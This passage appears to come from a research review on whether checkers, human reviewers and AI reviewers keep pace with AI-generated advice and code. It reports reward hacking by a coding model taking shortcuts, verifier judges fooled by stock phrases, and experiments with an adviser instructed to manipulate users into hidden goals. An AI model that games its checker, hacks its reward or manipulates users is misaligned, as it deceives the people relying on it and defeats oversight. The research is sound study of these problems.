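This is 1 minus the residual error. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answers more reliable. The table applies Iyengar's formula to a model that is right 27% of the time on every problem and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | At least one is right | The office uses a right answer |
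|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 72% | 54% |
| 16 | 99% | 62% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 62% |

Adding judges raises this ceiling only if they disagree about the wrong answers. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B to problems from MATH-500, a related benchmark. For a third of them, at least six of eight AI judges marked the answer correct. A majority vote amplifies the most common verdict, so a panel almost always accepts a wrong answer that most of its judges would accept individually.

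Going from one judge to a majority vote lowers the ceiling exactly when

increase in wrong answers accepted > increase in right answers accepted,

with both increases measured as multiples of what one judge accepts. In an example of Iyengar's, 40% of answers are right, and every judge accepts the same 90% of those. Among the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive enough to fool three judges in four, and the rest fool one in 20. One judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and 56% of everything it accepts is right. A very large panel accepts all the persuasive wrong answers and none of the others. That is 60% of the wrong answers, so only half of what the panel accepts is right.

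Real judges met this condition on MATH-500. When Iyengar replaced one verdict with the majority of nine, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of 5.2%, while acceptance of right answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a relative increase of 2.6%. The success rate barely changed (by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points), so the extra verdicts were wasted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

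The answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for answers chosen using the judges. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than the answer chosen using a single judge.

Every fixed rule for dividing the budget fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best possible choice in some setting. One that Iyengar adapted from Singhi and colleagues' formula lost about 12 points on MATH because, at small budgets, it selected a model that would exceed the budget in a single run. Iyengar's own method first measures the models and checkers on sample tasks with known answers, then sets the number of attempts and checks. In each setting, a version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice. All this evidence comes from models released by 2025, so the measured rates are out of date, but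 the formulas still apply.

### When the advising model improves

A checker that stays the same while the advising model improves is likely to miss a larger share of the model's mistakes. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by comparing its standard tests with much more thorough ones. The standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this rate gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by programming ability.

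Checkers that return a score are easier to repair. On MATH-500, with the same pass mark for both advising models, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Iyengar then set a separate pass mark for each advising model, so that 90% of its right answers passed. After that, only nine of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce. An office that has some answers it knows are right can make the same adjustment whenever it changes its advising model. If its checker could only pass or fail an answer, the office would have to write better tests.

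A checker can fall behind in this way while the advice still improves. Suppose 40% of an advising model's answers are flawed, and the checker passes 32% of those and all the sound ones. About 17.6% of the released answers are then flawed. Now suppose a better model makes half as many mistakes, but the checker passes 83% of them, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. About 17.2% of the released answers are still flawed, so halving the model's mistakes has barely helped. If only 10% of the better model's answers were flawed, the share of flawed answers released would fall to 8.4%, but nearly all of that improvement would come from the advising model.

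The problem gets worse when developers train the advising model to satisfy the checker. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no fixed checker can stay effective during such training, because every checker measures only a substitute for what people want, and a stronger model finds more ways to satisfy the checker without giving people what they want.

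The Qwen team trained a coding model with automatic tests as the reward. On three benchmarks, an average of 28.57% of its solutions passed the tests after the model took a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised known shortcuts. Another AI model regularly reviewed new attempts to find shortcuts the monitor didn't yet detect. With the monitor, the share of solutions that passed after a shortcut fell to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

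The first model passed about 69% of the tests in total, compared with 61% for the second, so it would look better on test results alone. But the monitor also supplied the scores, so any shortcut it never learned to recognise would count as honest work.

Like training, choosing among many attempts creates this pressure. Montgomery and colleagues found that as the number of attempts grew, choosing the highest-scoring one stopped improving accuracy and eventually reduced it, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that happen to score well. An office that asks for 50 drafts and uses the one its checker scores highest takes the same risk.

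Some checkers are easy to fool without any training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of earlier measurements, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. The rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. All three models date from 2024. Other checkers were too strict. One scoring model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

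These results give good reason to expect a fixed checker to fall behind. They don't show whether an office can keep up by upgrading both models together, because none of the tests covers successive pairs of 2026 advising and checking models. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* kept up in one training run, with continual updates.

### Advice without an answer key

Most of these benchmarks treat an answer as either right or wrong. A memo can have correct figures and a sensible recommendation but badly underestimate a risk, and two competent managers may disagree about whether to pass it. Someone would have to choose a standard before marking such memos, and a checker's score would depend partly on that choice.

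People may not fully know their own standard. The Qwen team observes that someone who requests software often can't say everything they want until they see a result that lacks it. Even in coding, some of the team's test suites checked things the instructions never mentioned. The strict proof checker similarly rejected a proof over a condition that specialists leave unstated. Business advice relies on many such unstated understandings, for example that a company won't sell its main brand to pay for an expansion.

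Averages can also hide poor judgment of individual cases. The Qwen team had AI judges score websites built by eight models, using detailed checklists. The judges ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. But when comparing individual websites, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Such judges would be much less useful for deciding whether to approve a particular memo than for choosing which advising model to buy.

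Some parts of a memo resemble benchmark problems. An office can test its checker on sales figures, contract dates and arithmetic with known answers, then apply the measured error rates to similar claims in new memos. To test the checker on the recommendation itself, the office would need many past recommendations from the same advising model and a reliable way to tell which were good. Knowing how a recommendation turned out isn't enough, because outcomes don't always match the quality of the advice.

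## Experiments with people who receive AI advice and AI checks

Benchmarks measure whether a checker's verdicts are correct, but in an office a correct warning helps only if the reader notices it, understands it and changes the decision in time. Suppose a checking model flags 80% of flawed memos, and the manager reads 70% of the flags before signing and responds correctly to 80% of those. The check then stops about 45% of the flawed memos. A checker that flagged 90% would raise this only to about 50%. A false alarm can also lead the manager to drop good advice.

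### Private warnings about a manipulative adviser

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested AI warnings on 120 people who made decisions while chatting with an AI adviser. In half of the conversations, the researchers instructed the adviser (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) to persuade the person to go along with a hidden goal. Some participants had a "warden", the weaker model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the conversation and could send them a private note after each of the adviser's messages. The warden couldn't block or change the adviser's messages.

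Each person went through four scenarios, two with a manipulative adviser and two with an honest one:

- Hiring: the person chose between two candidates, and the manipulative adviser pushed the weaker one.
- File access: the person set up a website with a coding assistant, which tried to get access to their entire home folder.
- Board pitch: the person chose a safe or a bold strategy to present, and the adviser pushed the bold one although the data favoured the safe one.
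- Investment: the person chose one of three funds to maximise returns, and the adviser pushed a worse fund that earned it a high fee.

Decisions matched the manipulative adviser's goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Both figures include people who would have made the same choice anyway, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone.

The warden lowered the manipulative adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in the file access scenario and 38 in the board pitch. The drop in the hiring scenario was only 19 points, which could be due to chance. It may have been smaller because the hiring decision depended more on judgment. A person can calculate a fund's expected return, and a simple website clearly doesn't need access to someone's whole home folder, but an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths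 and weaknesses can look a lot like an attempt to steer the decision.

The warden made that mistake with honest advisers too. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the investment scenario, for example, the warden treated sound advice about expected returns as possible manipulation. Some of the loss was harmless because people who refused a justified request for folder access usually offered to share the specific files instead.

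If all wrong decisions are equally harmful, these results imply that a warden is worthwhile only when more than about one adviser in five is manipulative. If only one in a hundred were manipulative, the warden would cause about 24 wrong decisions for each one it prevented. The threshold would be much lower where manipulation does far more damage than excessive caution, as it might in decisions about file access.

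Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations with AI models in place of people. Across 14 scenarios, manipulative advisers reached their goal 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Even wardens no more capable than the model they were protecting cut the rate to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8%. Manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only announce a risk.

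The simulations are less useful for predicting how people will react. Simulated people usually followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, and the loss with honest advisers was also larger, at 14.8 points.

The experiment with real people shows that a timely note from a cheap model can change what they decide. But participants made a few hypothetical decisions in one sitting, with an adviser instructed to manipulate them. The results don't show how often AI advisers manipulate people without such instructions, or whether people would still read the notes after a month of false alarms. The warden also looked for signs of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. An adviser that is honestly mistaken about an import duty may not show these signs.

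### Checking an answer after reading it

Someone who has already read the advice may find an honest mistake harder to spot. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to check AI answers on subjects they mostly knew little about: medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI's answer was right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

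In one study, 192 people made their own guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below that of the AI alone. Half of them had first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers. The arguments made no clear difference overall, but they helped on the questions that the AI got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which the person reached the right answer even though the AI had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the AI in different ways. These methods may fail with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

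People in the other study had more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, for a fee of $17.50 each. They read GPT-4's answer before starting their research, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

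Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer unread. Ten more people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, though two others did very badly.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. After doing their own research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong and even when they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They may have found support for one of the AI's claims and taken it as support for the AI's conclusion.

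The list may have failed for simpler reasons. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help, and following the list may have distracted people from their own ideas.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, but a more accurate model makes it harder for a reviewer to improve the results. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its mistakes but wrongly rejects 3% of its correct answers lowers overall accuracy.

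### Debates with human judges

In theory, a second model can help by pointing out the flaw in the first model's argument. Two recent studies tested whether such debates help human judges. Both compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participants could question them. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single AI adviser, left it at about 60%.

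Debate helped people keep correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several versions of a similar experiment. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic. After individual judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy again had no benefit. However, the debate group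 started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it might have improved somewhat without any help.

Groups did better when their members voted independently. Giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another instead added nothing to what people had gained from reading it. An office that wants several opinions on a disputed memo might therefore do better to collect separate votes than to hold a meeting.

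Using an AI judge would save human time, but debate had mixed effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real adviser normally argues for the answer it considers most likely. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method such as debate did better than people who consulted a leading model arguing for its own answer. The two debate studies show that hearing both sides can protect people from a persuasive adviser that is wrong, but they don't show that it works better than consulting an adviser that is usually right.

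### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested having people check only what the AI is unsure about. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of its verdicts that agreed as its confidence.

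The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different kinds of AI help with the doubtful sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Only showing raters search results and quotations that the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy overall. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the sentences where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. With this help and several ratings per sentence, the combined system reached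 91.3% accuracy.

These raters worked through about 15 sentences an hour. Having one rater check each doubtful sentence would take about 19 hours and correct a net 41 of the AI's mistakes, or one every 28 minutes. Pooling about five ratings per sentence would take about 95 hours and correct a net 67, or one every 85 minutes.

The value of the help also changed as the raters improved with practice. In a later round, the quotations made no clear difference, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those who worked alone.

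Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem with other kinds of help. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, ranging from checking facts to spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time.

People could add information that a second model couldn't. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have scored 78%.

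With AI help, people were much less likely to be right on questions that the AI got wrong. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each, they were right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, down from 36.7% without help. In another setup, Gemini divided the task into smaller parts and mostly filled in the answers itself. People were right on 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, down from 36.2%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions that the AI got right.

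Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change. The pattern is still a concern for offices, which pay human reviewers largely to catch the mistakes their AI models miss. Measuring only the reviewers' overall accuracy would hide the loss.

The researchers also could not reliably tell when to trust the people. They tried many rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, based on measures such as confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the results, the combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources.

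A 2025 medical study had more favourable results. Google researchers tested g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients but is barred from giving them individual medical advice. It writes up the case and proposes a diagnosis and treatment plan, which a physician reviews. In 60 simulated cases, physicians made better decisions when they oversaw g-AMIE than when they oversaw clinicians working under the same restrictions. Oversight also took less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. But the clinicians were not used to the restrictions, and the time comparison was between separate studies.

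### Accuracy, time and over-reliance

These experiments used very different questions, so their accuracy figures don't show which kind of check is best. For each experiment, the table instead compares what people gained with the time they spent and how much they relied on the AI when it was wrong.

| Experiment | Result | Human time | Reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues, warden | Manipulation succeeded 35 points less often | A chat of 9 to 11 turns per decision | False warnings cost 8.6 points with honest advisers |
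| Recchia and colleagues, chat | 55% to 71%, with the AI alone at 75% | About 7 minutes per question | People moved towards wrong answers, though less than towards right ones |
| Same, online research | 73% with the AI's list, 74% without | About 20 minutes per question | Research increased confidence in wrong answers |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% to 70.1% | About 11 minutes per claim | People gave up fewer correct answers than with one adviser |
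| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% to 57.6% | Up to 600 words to read | Individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time |
| Jain and colleagues, quotations | 87.7% for the AI alone, 91.3% combined | About 4 minutes per rating, with several ratings per sentence | No clear harm where the AI was wrong |
| Shi and colleagues, answers or subtasks | 62.5% to between 61.7% and 64.5% | Extra time brought no consistent gain | People corrected far fewer AI mistakes |

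More time did not reliably lead to better decisions. The freelancers spent 20 minutes on each question and did no better than if they had accepted the AI's answer, while a warden's note takes seconds to read. The kind of information people saw seems to have mattered more. They tended to do better when the AI gave them an opposing argument or evidence to judge for themselves, and worse at catching its mistakes when it gave them its conclusion.

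This suggests that an office reviewer should see the sources and any objections before learning whether the checking model approved the memo. Hiding the memo's own recommendation would be harder, since that is usually what the reviewer has to judge. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on business advice.

### When there is too much to review

The people in these experiments had a limited number of items to check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps on a person's behalf, produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The person has to follow all this while judging whether the work serves their goal. Someone who reads only the final result may miss a mistake made along the way.

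They also argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. People who rarely do a task themselves get worse at noticing when something is wrong, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. If developers then train models on people's approvals, careless approvals could reward reports that are easy to skim, and people would review the next reports even less carefully.

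One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. The Google DeepMind results give both sides some support. Unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, so practice probably helped. But they were checking single sentences, and even the practised raters did worse when they saw the AI's verdicts.

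Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, take regular breaks and sometimes do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This would give an office a rough false acceptance rate for its human reviewers, if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the AI's real ones. But managers could use the results to punish reviewers instead of giving them a rest or fewer memos.

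A different approach is to test whether people understand the work they approve. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose such tests at AI companies, where models now write most of the new code. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

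In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor selects a piece of work, studies it and questions the team responsible for it, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The team can use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. For each important part of the work, at least one person must be able to explain how it was designed, how it behaves and why the team made its main choices. The team doesn't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field already understands.

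If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, including withdrawing earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

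The company would audit only a sample. If a share *p* of all its projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. When 5% would fail, it takes 90.

As with audits of memos, the sample doesn't need to grow with the volume of work, but a team that produces twice as much has to spend more time understanding it. Comprehension audits can therefore show whether human understanding has kept pace, but they don't help people understand the work faster. A company that enforced them might have to slow production to what its people can absorb.

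An office could question its managers about memos in the same way. A manager who approved a plan to enter Brazil should be able to say which assumption matters most and what would reverse the recommendation. But the manager could answer both questions well while relying on the same outdated import duty figure as the AI, so the auditor would also have to check the facts.

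## Records from software teams that use AI to write and review code

Many software teams already work like the office in the memo example. AI models write much of the code and comment on it, and a person usually decides whether to accept it. The teams' tools log each step with a time and a name, so researchers can follow hundreds of thousands of people for years instead of testing a few hundred for an hour. Few other kinds of office work use AI so much for both writing and checking and keep such complete records.

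Programmers save their work in small batches called *commits*. A *pull request* is a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared version of a program. In a *review*, someone other than the author reads the pull request and approves it, asks for changes or turns it down. A *release* is a numbered version of the program that the team packages for use.

### Much more code, a little more software

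In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the extra code gets along this path. For more than 100,000 developers, they combined public records from GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

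The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the cumulative effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of activity before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
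| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right shoes. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

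A value of 0.25 is close to the shoes. If *A* is the amount of AI-written work, *H* is the amount of human effort, and both matter equally, the standard formula with this elasticity is

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Both amounts start at 1. Doubling the AI-written work raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and the paper's model stacks several such steps, but its ceiling has the same cause.

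Review is only part of the human effort in this model, since people also decide what to build and when to release it. A team that releases once a month might keep to that schedule and put more into each release, in which case counting releases would understate its progress.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown quickly in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The data can't show whether this is because the additional apps aren't very good or because people need longer to find them. If few people want the extra software, faster review won't help much.

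### Slower reviews, even with AI reviewers

Companies' internal records show more clearly where code is delayed. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, whose product lets firms monitor their engineering teams. The data link coding activity to task lists, calendars and the dates when firms adopted AI tools. Chen and Stratton compared early adopters with firms that adopted the tools later or not at all.

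This comparison works only if the firms would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. But firms expecting a rush of work may have sped up these steps.

The November 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports its results. After firms adopted AI agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, but finished tasks rose by only 13.7%, an increase Chen and Stratton call borderline. In their August version, with data up to March, pull requests had risen by 23%. Better agents might explain the larger November figure, but the set of firms had also changed.

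The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Developers waited longer for a reviewer to start, and reviews took longer and produced 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms used 22.7% less labour for coding and 43.4% more for review. The number of reported bugs per developer did not change significantly.

These firms got worse on two of the three tests for keeping pace. Review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each one took roughly 6% more labour to review, and latency got much worse. Residual error, the third test, seems to have held steady, as far as bug reports can show. The firms apparently kept errors down by having people do more checking and letting the work wait.

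Two days before writing about the paper, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large volumes of AI-written code by approving it without properly checking it. He withdrew that claim after reading the results, and now describes review as a safeguard that works but is under heavy load.

He cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is a poor guide to serious outages, which the paper doesn't measure. In one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer said AI-generated commits had caused outages, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code. Some bugs also take months to appear, so the newest code in the data may contain many that nobody had reported by August.

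Woodruff reports that 79.1% of these firms had already adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. So adopting these tools doesn't eliminate the review queue. It may still shorten the queue, since delays might have been longer without the tools. To find out, researchers would have to compare firms that adopted AI review at different times, as Chen and Stratton did for AI coding.

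Hiring more reviewers may not help much either. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had assigned reviewers at random. Review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of the program, and new employees need time to learn it.

### What faster review would be worth

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, and firms would produce 2.8 times as much as in the first scenario. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves. But the simulation doesn't test whether AI can speed up review that much.

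The second forecast worries Woodruff because it gives executives a reason to push for faster reviews. Smaller changes and better tests would make a real review quicker, but a manager could cut approval times just as much by letting more changes through automatically or having one model sign off on another's work. A dashboard would show no difference between the two approaches until the faults emerged, perhaps months later.

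Many companies don't collect the figures needed to judge whether their checking is keeping pace with AI-generated code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached the finished product, while 30% said they tracked how many AI tokens they used. Almost a quarter said they tracked no review metrics.

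In the survey, 45% of respondents named code review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Since adopting AI, 38% had seen review cycles slow down and 25% had seen them speed up. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that review is the main obstacle, but the answers are broadly consistent with Chen and Stratton's records.

Nearly half of the respondents (47%) said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. This arrangement is the most likely to miss errors that the writer and reviewer share. Even so, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code. However, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

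CodeRabbit's own engineers skip human review for most low-risk changes. Harjot Gill, the company's chief executive, told Kerner that it tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review needs human review until their record improves. An office could apply this rule to its memos only if it eventually found out which ones had been wrong.

### Busy reviewers use more AI

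The largest survey of reviewers has what at first sight is the least encouraging result about AI review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed another 2,590. Among those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier.

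Developers who used AI for review reported, on average, slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had never used it. Yet 78% of those who used it said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. Similarly, 68% said it had made them faster, and 11% said slower.

Reverse causation could explain the contradiction, because people with too many reviews have the strongest reason to try AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could take up eight hours a day.

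Suppose one developer receives ten pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes reviewing each without AI. Another receives 40 and uses AI to cut each review from 30 minutes to 20. The second developer spends more than 13 hours a week on reviews, compared with five for the first, and will probably report more difficulty keeping up, even though AI saves them almost seven hours a week.

The correlation was also weak, at 0.16, so AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in difficulty. The survey had few non-users for comparison, because 82% of respondents had used AI for review and only 1% had no experience of AI review. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that AI makes the problem worse, but it does show that widespread AI review had not solved the problem at this company by the summer of 2026.

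The favourable ratings don't prove a benefit either, because people were estimating their own speed and quality and couldn't count the flaws they had missed. About half (54%) said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. At least half the time, 46% worried that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate.

A company could avoid reverse causation by choosing at random which reviewers get AI help. Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, describes its own experiment in which it turned on AI code review for 18 engineers. The number of pull requests they completed more than doubled. They did not write more code, which suggests that they split their work into smaller pieces. Smaller pull requests are easier to review, so this could be an improvement, but the count would have risen even if the engineers had finished no additional work. The experiment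 is also weak evidence about other firms, because it covered only 18 people at a company that sells tools for measuring engineers.

### Work that authors leave to reviewers

AI-written code can be harder to review because its author may not understand it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of those asked said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee asked an author about a choice in the code, and the author replied, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

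*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. The practitioners did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. If any of these is missing, the reviewer has to supply it, a burden the paper calls "reviewability debt". The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

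Developers at the company that Newman and colleagues studied preferred remedies that return work from the reviewer to the author. When asked for the two most helpful practices they had used or seen, apart from AI review, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about what the author intended. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours to review. These are opinions, not measured effects, but they suggest a better use of AI than adding comments to a pull request that a person already has to read. If the author runs the AI check first and fixes what it finds, the reviewer receives a cleaner change and may need fewer rounds of review.

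The same could work for memos if analysts ran the checking model before submitting them and added a paragraph on why the recommendation follows.

### An AI reviewer in daily use

OpenAI uses AI to check code more extensively than most companies. Trębacz and colleagues report that the company's AI reviewer examined every internal pull request and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 external ones a day. If people spent 15 minutes on each external request, the work would take more than 3,000 full-time reviewers.

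The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests. A comment that leads to a change was probably useful, although an author may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer.

The lower rate for Codex could mean that the reviewer raised more false alarms on AI-written code, or that people who delegate their code to an agent are less careful about addressing comments. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. However, the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the reviewer would not comment on a mistake they share. The rate at which people act on comments can't reveal such mistakes.

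The reviewer favours precision over recall. *Precision* is the share of its warnings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real problems that it catches. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment to appear only if it is likely to do more good than harm:

value of a comment = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

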